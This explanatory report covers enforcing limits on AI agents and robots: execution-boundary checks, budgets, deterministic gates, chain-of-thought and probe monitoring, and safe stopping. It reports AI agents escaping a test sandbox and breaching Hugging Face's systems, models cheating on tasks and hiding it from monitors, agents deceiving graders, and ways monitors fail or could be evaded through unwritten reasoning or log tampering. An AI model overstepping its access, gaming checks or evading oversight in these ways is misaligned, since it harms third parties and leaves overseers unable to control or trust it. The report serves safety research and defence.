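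If the yard robot worked this way, it might repeat these steps every tenth of a second. The neural network proposes a command, such as "continue at 2 metres per second". The fallback controller, which may be another neural network, adds what should come next, such as "then brake until stationary". The monitor calculates where the whole plan would take the robot. If the robot would come to rest inside the fence, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. If it wouldn't, or if the calculation takes too long, the monitor discards the plan and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed, which is to brake.

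The proof assumes that the robot begins with a stored plan that is permanently safe, meaning that following it to the end, and then repeating its last command forever, never breaks a limit. The monitor replaces that plan only with another permanently safe one, so the robot always has and follows a permanently safe plan, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof also assumes that the monitor's calculations are right for every disturbance that can occur. If they didn't allow for ice, for example, a plan that was calculated to end inside the fence may end outside it.

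Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor could reject every new plan. They therefore also proved that the main controller keeps full control, provided that all its commands are recoverable, that the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the monitor accepts every safe plan. In one test, they simulated F-16s that all had to cross the same circle. Two of the aircraft collided when neural networks controlled them without the monitor. With the monitor, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. They circled as if on a roundabout, a manoeuvre that emerged from the checks.

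Monitoring a car is harder than monitoring the yard robot, because the car's monitor has to detect obstacles that are on no map. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car a monitor that uses a geometric method to find obstacles in LiDAR measurements. Engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for this method to detect it at a given distance, and from that the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The team then made the car's learned driver overlook a stationary obstacle in its lane by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. Without a monitor, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With either the new monitor or an earlier version, the car never hit the obstacle but ended every run stopped in front of it.

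The two monitors differed when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger. Without a monitor, the car completed all ten runs. With the earlier monitor it completed only one, because it made emergency stops for an obstacle it would have passed. The new monitor also used the learned driver's estimate of where the lanes were, and often just released the throttle. With it, the car completed seven runs.

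Safety standards forbid a monitor to use unverified information from the system it monitors, and the lane estimate is unverified. Bansal and colleagues prove that their new monitor still protects against missed obstacles if faults in finding lanes and obstacles are independent. If both go wrong together, it may protect the car less well than the earlier monitor. They assume the faults are independent in their test car, although one learned model finds both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so heavy snow might disrupt both at once. They also assume that obstacles don't move and that the sensors and brakes work.

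### Checks at the execution boundary

A check can hold a software agent's action before it takes effect. For example, it can hold a payment for a second or a week, and no money moves in the meantime. The natural place for the check is the execution boundary, which *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes as the only place where enforcement is possible.

Developers use several kinds of check to enforce limits. A tool allowlist names the tools that the agent may use, so an agent without a payment tool can't make payments. A permission rule allows or blocks each request based on details such as the amount and the supplier. A budget caps the total money, time or computing that the agent may use. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can run code without reaching the firm's other files or, usually, the internet. An approval step holds an action until a person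 agrees to it.

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe software that combines most of these. The model can only propose actions. The program around it decides whether each one may go ahead, asks the user to confirm risky ones, and records what happened so someone can reconstruct it later. They state that Agentao gives no formal guarantee of safety and doesn't remove the need for secure tools. Unlike the robot's monitor, Agentao has no equation that separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones.

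Allowlists also depend on how an organisation sets them up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gets many of its tools from separate programs called tool servers. An organisation can list the servers it permits, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the list is only advisory until the organisation locks it. Some organisations had used the list to block some of their own centrally managed servers, but a newer version of the software no longer applies the list to those servers, so they load without notice the first time each user starts it. Most of these settings control only whether a server loads, not what its tools may do. A firm that permits an accounting server so that its agent can read invoices may find that the agent can also pay them.

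### Instructions compared with filters

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it the limit. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well this works for tools. The study used 507 tools for payments, messaging, programming and other jobs, and gave each agent a role that covered only one kind of tool. It set 200 tasks that encouraged the agent to use a tool outside its role. For example, one task asked an agent whose role was customer records to update a client's details and also charge the client's card.

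Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received a list of all the relevant tools, permitted and forbidden, with no instructions about which it could use. In the second, its instructions named the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, a filter between the model and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

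| Model | No instructions | Allowlist in the instructions | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The description of the experiment shows that the models in the first column had no guidance, although the paper's abstract suggests that they had been told not to use the forbidden tools, and Lee and Lee repeat this. A fair test of written limits therefore compares the second and third columns. Written limits helped a great deal with Llama and very little with Qwen, and Uppala found no way to predict this difference from the models' general ability.

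The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool it doesn't have, and if it names one anyway, the filter checks again and blocks the call. The result would be the same for a much more capable model, as long as the filter worked and had the right list. The filter also adds little delay. It typically took about 1.5 milliseconds, while a model's response usually takes between half a second and 30 seconds.

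The figures in the second column probably overstate the problem for current models. All three models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, the tasks were designed to mislead, and the models had to choose a tool and couldn't decline. In a further test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that they couldn't fulfil with permitted tools. Haiku called no tool 99 per cent of the time, with or without the filter. Qwen called none 35 per cent of the time with written limits and 86 per cent with the filter. On ordinary requests, the filter never blocked a permitted call, but the shorter list of tools changed how well the models did. Llama's success rate rose from 78 per cent with written limits to 82 per cent with the filter, and Qwen's fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

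Filtering which tools an agent can use doesn't control what a permitted tool returns. Lee and Lee, of the Korea Trade Network, studied agents that read trade documents under contracts requiring certain fields to stay hidden. When only the agent's instructions stated the requirement, the protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When a check on the tool call removed the fields first, none reached the model. But in all seven cases where protected information lay outside the named fields, it got through. In separate trials with adversarial requests, filtering the list of tools made almost no difference. Protected information leaked 56 times out of 219 with instructions alone and 54 times with the filter.

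### Budgets

In late 2025, two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses this case to show why an agent needs a budget enforced from outside. Models often exceed a tight budget even when their instructions state it.

An outside monitor can't stop an agent exactly at its token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The monitor gets a call's full token count only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't keep the current one within budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. A monitor can enforce limits on the number of calls or rounds exactly, because it can count each one before it starts.

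A token limit needs a safety margin, much as the robot needs stopping distance. If a single call can use up to 10,000 tokens and the total must never exceed 40,000, the monitor has to refuse new calls once the total passes 30,000. Capping the length of each reply reduces the margin needed, just as a lower top speed lets the robot go closer to the fence.

Ye and Tan tested budgets on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. With a contract that set a budget, the pair used an average of about 3,500 tokens per problem, 90 per cent fewer than the 34,600 they used without one. Token use also varied far less between problems, mainly because runaway loops stopped. The pair solved 53 per cent of the problems with a contract and 60 per cent without one. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The budget may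 not account for all of the reduction in tokens, because the contract also cut the maximum number of rounds from six to three and reminded the agents how much of their budget was left.

### Deterministic gates

Filters and budgets mostly restrict an agent, but a well-chosen check can also help it do its job, as Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's booking tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify, receive no error message and report that all went well. When the agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, 78 per cent of its observed failures were silent, meaning that the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

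The team added four gates. Each is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed action and the current records just before a change, then either allows the change or rejects it and gives the reason. The gates are deterministic, so the same action and records always produce the same decision. They don't use a language model, and their decisions don't depend on the agent's reasoning or what the customer says.

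With the gates, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share it completed correctly in all five of five runs rose from 8 to 26 per cent. With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the team ran that test only once, and the true gain could be close to zero. In one task, where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, the agent acted correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

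Nearly all of the gain came from a single gate, which checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation. It blocked 161 actions, all correctly, while the gate for baggage changes blocked 42, only two of them correctly. A badly written deterministic gate makes the same mistake every time, and someone has to compare its decisions with the correct ones to find out. The team also tested the gates on the same tasks it used to write them, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. A set of gates brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes.

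In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The gates were also set to let an action through if their own code crashed, to avoid blocking good actions by mistake. Black-Box Simplex instead returns to its last safe plan when a check fails to finish, but a software agent usually has no such plan stored.

### What a monitor needs

To enforce a limit without understanding a system's reasoning, engineers need a limit that a program can compute, a monitor that receives the relevant facts, and a safe fallback. The yard robot has all three. The fence is a line on a map, the monitor needs little more than position and speed, and braking inside the yard usually does no harm.

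A program can check the purchasing agent's £500 cap but not its ban on personal purchases, because a payment request doesn't show who will use the coffee machine. Reddy and colleagues restrict their gates to rules that a program can decide from the current records and the proposed action, and leave out policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. Many of the limits that a firm cares about most need such interpretation or judgement.

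A monitor that checks single actions also misses the plan behind them. The robot's monitor can check only the fence line, because every route out of the yard crosses it. But a software agent can reach a harmful result through steps that are each permitted, as with the split orders, and a running total won't catch every such plan. Lee and Lee, whose own checks examine one action at a time, think this weakness probably matters most, because a planning agent works by breaking a goal into permitted steps.

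Even a sandbox, which most resembles a physical barrier, depends on its builders having found every way out. In July 2026, in what Lee and Lee call the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, AI agents in a test environment without direct internet access got into another company's live systems. They started from a service the environment allowed them to use and exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its products. It reported that those safeguards can make such attempts more than a hundred times rarer, but they do not rule them out.

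A safe fallback can be just as hard to find. Blocking a payment for a box of toner is harmless, but blocking one partway through a larger task may not be. Suppose the agent is switching the office to a cheaper internet provider. It cancels the old contract in the morning, and the monitor blocks the first payment to the new provider that afternoon. The office loses its connection even though the monitor applied its rule correctly.

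## Can the system's reasoning be watched for signs that it will exceed its limits?

When the purchasing agent splits its £1,470 order into three, each payment passes its check. But the agent may have written beforehand, "The limit blocks the full order, so I'll place three smaller ones." Anyone who read that would know the plan before the first payment. A reader might also have caught the switch of internet provider before the agent cancelled the old contract.

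The chain of thought could also help reveal the purpose of an action. Before ordering the coffee machine, the agent may have written that an employee wants one for her kitchen at home. All this depends on the agent writing such things down, and on the text reflecting what drives its decisions.

### How a reasoning monitor works

The monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the agent's limits and task, the text the agent has written so far and often its actions. It returns a score, say from 0 to 100, for how likely the agent is to exceed its limits, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. If the score passes a threshold, software holds the next action or alerts a person. Some monitors only read stored records afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls this offline monitoring and lists it separately from measures that block actions. Offline monitors detect a breach too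 late to prevent it, but their results may help people prevent later ones.

Researchers test a monitor on runs whose outcome they already know, measuring the share of bad runs it catches and the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold, the score needed to trigger an alarm, tends to lower both shares. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents a day, and ten are about to exceed their limits. At a threshold of 60, the monitor might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the rest, or about 200 runs. At a threshold of 90, it might wrongly flag only ten runs but catch only six of the bad ones. About 96 per cent of the alarms at the lower threshold would be false, because harmless runs are so much more common. Each false alarm takes up someone's time and may interrupt useful work.

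Anthropic ran a search on this scale in 2026, after finding that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the search began with a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, from January, because it didn't include the right transcripts.

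A system's chain of thought can reveal a lot that a record of its actions does not. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, had one OpenAI model monitor a stronger one that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60 per cent of the cheating from the actions alone and 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that an AI review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 had detected many cases of cheating.

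### Does written reasoning show what drives the decision?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives a model's decision. They can't observe the cause directly, so they often change something in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, or had the user suggest a wrong answer. These changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned them.

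Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions and measured how often a model mentioned the hint when it switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by cheating. It learned to cheat on more than 99 per cent of the problems, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the cheat less than 2 per cent of the time.

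These results probably make monitoring look worse than it is, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. The purchasing agent could choose the top-ranked toner this way. Splitting an order, timing the parts and keeping the total out of the monthly report takes more steps, and the agent may need to write some of them down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for monitoring, which it calls a "new and fragile opportunity". The signatories of this position paper included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments in which models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were hard enough, because the text was a necessary part of the computation.

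For safety, it may be enough that the system's written reasoning lets a reader predict misbehaviour, even if it leaves out some of the causes. Researchers call this monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two rough measures of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can score both from a standard prompt, so a developer could compare each new version of a model with the last, though high scores wouldn't prove that a monitor will catch a harmful plan.

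Monitoring can fail even when a task is difficult enough that the agent has to write out its reasoning (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen. The purchasing agent might write nothing about splitting the order, or it might use a shorthand that nobody else can follow, or it might state the plan clearly and the monitor might still decide that three small orders are fine. A better monitor could correct the third failure, but it couldn't recover information that the agent never wrote down.

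Training can make the problem worse. When Baker and colleagues also penalized their model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who want a monitor to stay useful therefore have a reason not to score the reasoning, even when it contains something alarming. This is hard to do consistently. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August 2026 risk report, that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

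Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewarded models for reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour. Monitorability improved across the settings tested, both in models where it had deteriorated and in models where it hadn't. It is still unclear how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

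### Reasoning that is not written out

A language model works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For each token, it passes vectors through a stack of layers, then chooses one token to add to the text. Later passes can use some of the earlier internal results, but if a chain of reasoning has more successive steps than the stack has layers, the model has to carry it forward through the text. This is why hard problems tend to produce readable reasoning.

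The text can carry only a little information at each step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 65,536 bits, although the network wouldn't use all of them. A model that could pass whole vectors from one step to the next might reason more efficiently, but a monitor would have no text to read.

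Researchers have built such models in two main ways. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) fed the vector from the end of one pass back in as the next input, without choosing a token. The other way is a looped model, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes anything. The early examples were small. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a well-known looped model from 2025 had 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

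By autumn 2026 researchers were testing how this affects monitoring. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a September experiment on deep recurrent models, which reuse layers in this way. The experiment found them less robustly monitorable than ordinary models in one setting.

It is less clear how far leading commercial models have moved in this direction. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune article of 3 September on reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a new, more efficient architecture. The reports alarmed safety experts, who worried the architecture would make models harder to control. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its Astra-class models use tools, so it evidently expected them to write out at least some of their reasoning.

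Ordinary models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* warns that these gains already cast doubt on the future of monitoring. A developer can measure the change by forbidding a model to reason in text and checking which tasks it can still do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes such tests a condition for relying on monitoring in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only the unwritten reasoning it does within a single pass.

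If the text stops being informative, engineers could try to read the vectors directly. One method uses a probe, a small classifier that they train on internal activity from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector h by a learned weight and adds the results:

score = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that their probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats. It then caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

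A probe works even if the model writes nothing, and it needs little extra computation. But it detects only what it learned from its training examples, which may differ from the deception that matters. It also gives a number, whereas a chain of thought may name the supplier, the amount and the next step. *A Concrete Roadmap* suggests training another model to translate internal reasoning into text, but someone would still have to check that the text matched the reasoning.

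### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents left OpenAI's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They wrote a great deal of readable reasoning while doing this, but the alert that led OpenAI to the breach came eight days after it started. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
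|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had obtained disallowed internet access by this date. An internal team noticed some of this activity at around the same time. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
| 5–7 July | Staff investigated an outage that the agents had caused and tightened security. The tests then resumed. |
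| 8 July | Agents regained internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the alert with the breach and blocked the test from running at all. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved, including a leftover version that it found on 29 July. |

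OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first signs and the breach. The people who responded to the outage on 5 July didn't realize the significance of what the other team had noticed in May. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, doesn't cover those weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

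The June alert and the one on 19 July both came from cybersecurity tools that had detected unusual activity on the network or in user accounts, not from a reasoning monitor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already monitored reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It states that the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been by about 10 July, about nine days before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

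The claim is believable because the agents were so explicit. One wrote that its attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. But the claim is about a later monitor. While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved, so success on this incident is weak evidence of how well the monitor would do on a different one.

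OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor either. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical". A monitor that reacted to such words alone would have flagged agents that were behaving well.

An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had responded to it effectively. On 27 June, staff traced the alert to its source and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, the company expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the June alert, uncertainty about what the agents were doing would have been a reason to stop them.

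The 30 minutes start when OpenAI pages the responders. A separate goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause even if both targets are met. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems, but it might be too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in minutes.

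OpenAI is also developing ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down without human involvement. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to another OpenAI case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

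### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic uses monitoring partly as evidence that its models are safe. Its August 2026 risk report argues that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe, widespread misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

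A clean record is stronger evidence when the monitor is better at catching problems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If the monitor would catch such a problem 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would catch the problem only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 7 per cent.

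METR's doubts concern this second possibility. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the evidence in the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

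The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from the internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR reports that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. Outsiders can't easily check the point about monitoring because it rests on examples they haven't seen.

### When monitoring would stop working

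Reading a model's reasoning is most useful while the model needs to write out difficult plans and makes little effort to hide them. Both conditions largely held in July. The agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, but they described this openly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

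That could change before models stop writing in plain language. An agent with enough access could alter the records or disable the software that collects them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. Rein therefore recommends treating whatever an agent writes as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. The agent shouldn't hold credentials that would let it edit its own record.

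Tampering may leave traces, such as a gap in a log, but there may be none if the written reasoning gradually becomes less informative, because the text could remain fluent and sensible while the decisions happen elsewhere. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, which would look like good behaviour. To tell whether behaviour has improved or the reasoning has become less informative, developers need to keep testing what each new model can do without writing out its reasoning, and to run the monitor on misbehaviour they have planted. If the purchasing agent can plan the three £490 orders without writing out its reasoning, a lack of alarms is no reason to raise its £1,000 cap.

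## When a limit is reached, is stopping the safe thing to do?

Machines usually stop automatically when an alarm goes off, and builders of factory equipment have spent decades making such stops reliable. Whether a stopped machine is safe depends on where it is and what it was doing.

### How automatic stops work

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table combines the definitions in *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm maker Universal Robots, with the advice on emergencies in *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor.

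| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Suitable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | It brakes under control, then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | It brakes under control | On | No |

A category 0 stop needs little to work except the switch that cuts the power. But a heavy saw blade keeps spinning after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric, in *Definitions*, warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until the machine has coasted to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, so the machine usually stops sooner and along a more predictable path. The protection comes from cutting the power after a delay, and Schneider Electric notes that the controlled braking isn't itself safety-relevant. If a failed controller doesn't brake, the machine keeps moving during the delay and then coasts. A category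 2 stop lets an arm hold a heavy part in mid-air, but a fault could still move the arm.

The mechanism that stops a system shouldn't depend on that system to work. According to ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB's industrial arms, a sensor that detects a person can trigger a stop through a dedicated safety input. The signal doesn't have to wait for the program that plans the arm's movements.

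Chemical plants install safety instrumented systems, which are separate sets of sensors, logic and valves used only to shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. Suppose a control system fills a tank and closes the inlet at 80 per cent. If its level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, the control system will keep filling the tank. A second sensor at 95 per cent, wired to its own small computer, then closes a second valve. Power holds this valve open against a spring, so a power cut also stops the flow.

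A single sensor can cause a needless shutdown or miss a real overflow, so engineers often fit three and shut the process down when any two detect an overflow. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two give one is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The same calculation applies to missing a real overflow. But the sensors may not fail independently, because foam in the tank could make all three give a false reading at once. A manual from JVL, a motor manufacturer, says that the greater the hazard, the more reliable the protective measure must be.

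A watchdog timer stops a system whose controller has frozen. In the delivery robot, the computer that runs the neural network could send a signal every 50 milliseconds to a separate timer, which restarts its count each time. If 100 milliseconds pass without a signal, the timer applies the brakes. At 2 metres per second, that wait adds 0.2 metres to the 1.4 metres the robot needs to stop.

The watchdog detects a missing signal but not a bad decision, since a network that is steering at the fence can keep sending its signal. It can also miss a freeze if a small background program keeps sending the signal after the planning program has stopped. To prevent this, engineers make the signal depend on the planning program finishing each cycle.

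A software agent can have a similar safeguard. The firm's payment system could give the purchasing agent a login that expires after ten minutes, and renew it only while the monitor is running and reports no problem. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses access to the money within ten minutes, without anyone having to act. This works only if the agent can't renew the login itself.

### Arms, aircraft and cars

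When a robot arm loses power, springs typically clamp its brakes and the arm stays where it is. That is usually safe, but a suction gripper may drop the sheet of glass it was holding. If the arm has pinned someone against a table, the locked brakes will keep them there until somebody releases the brakes.

An aircraft has no safe state in the air. If its motors were cut, a quadcopter would fall and an airliner would glide. Flight planners therefore secure a safe state before take-off, for example by loading enough fuel to reach another airport. If something fails during the flight, the aircraft can switch to a reduced mode that keeps only the essential functions. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers normally prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft. If the computers lose reliable airspeed readings, they stop providing some of their protections but still respond to the pilots'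 controls.

Stopping a car in a fast lane is dangerous. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour, on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, or there is a severe failure, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, "a procedure aimed at minimising risks in traffic". The regulation lists possible stopping places, including an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the lane the car is already in.

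Some of these places are much safer than others. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour that slows by 4 metres per second every second takes about nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal to use that rate of braking for fallbacks in the new UN rules. If the car stops in its own lane, a driver following at 130 kilometres per hour who looks away for two seconds will cover 72 metres before noticing. The car has to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, perhaps using the sensor that has just failed.

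Legal definitions don't settle which risk is worse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a discussion draft, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition". SAE, the engineering society behind the industry's scale of automation levels, wanted more demanding guidance on the new UN rules. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes requiring a vehicle that has left its operational design domain to aim to stop in a safe location. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the UN text doesn't define an unsafe place to stop, or require a report when a car stops in one. A company could therefore report very few failed stops while its cars stopped in dangerous places.

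### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a manoeuvre meant to reach a safe state badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation commissioned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

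A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. It never recognized that someone was underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but her trapped body made a wheel slip, which triggered a reduced mode that slowed the car to a stop.

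Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems because they might make a car try to pull over after a crash when it shouldn't (NHTSA, 2023). Koopman recommends that a car that has hit something wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting might not have been enough, because the remote staff described the crash as a minor collision and Cruise's response team at first classed it as one. But the remote staff could see and hear that the car had hit someone, which the software had failed to work out.

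Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move off quickly because people had criticized earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. Driverless cars still do this. In July 2026 the regulator reported a "clear pattern" of them interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions a Waymo car in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building. If cars always had to stop and stay put, the pedestrian in San Francisco would not have been dragged, but more cars would block fire engines. It would be better to base the decision on whether the car has just hit something, provided the software can tell what it hit.

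### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose it is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, copying each record and then deleting the original. If a monitor halts it after 6,000, neither database is complete. If the agent copies and checks all the records before it deletes any, halting it at any point before the deletions leaves the old database intact.

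Databases can also group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a transfer takes £500 from one account and fails before adding it to the other, the database restores the first account. Returning to an earlier recorded state like this is called rollback. It works only for changes the database controls, so it can't reverse a van booking with one company and a driver booking with another.

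For such bookings, the agent needs compensating actions, which counteract a completed step rather than erase it. The designer writes one for each step, such as cancelling the van booking. If the fourth step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order, though the firm may still lose a £40 deposit.

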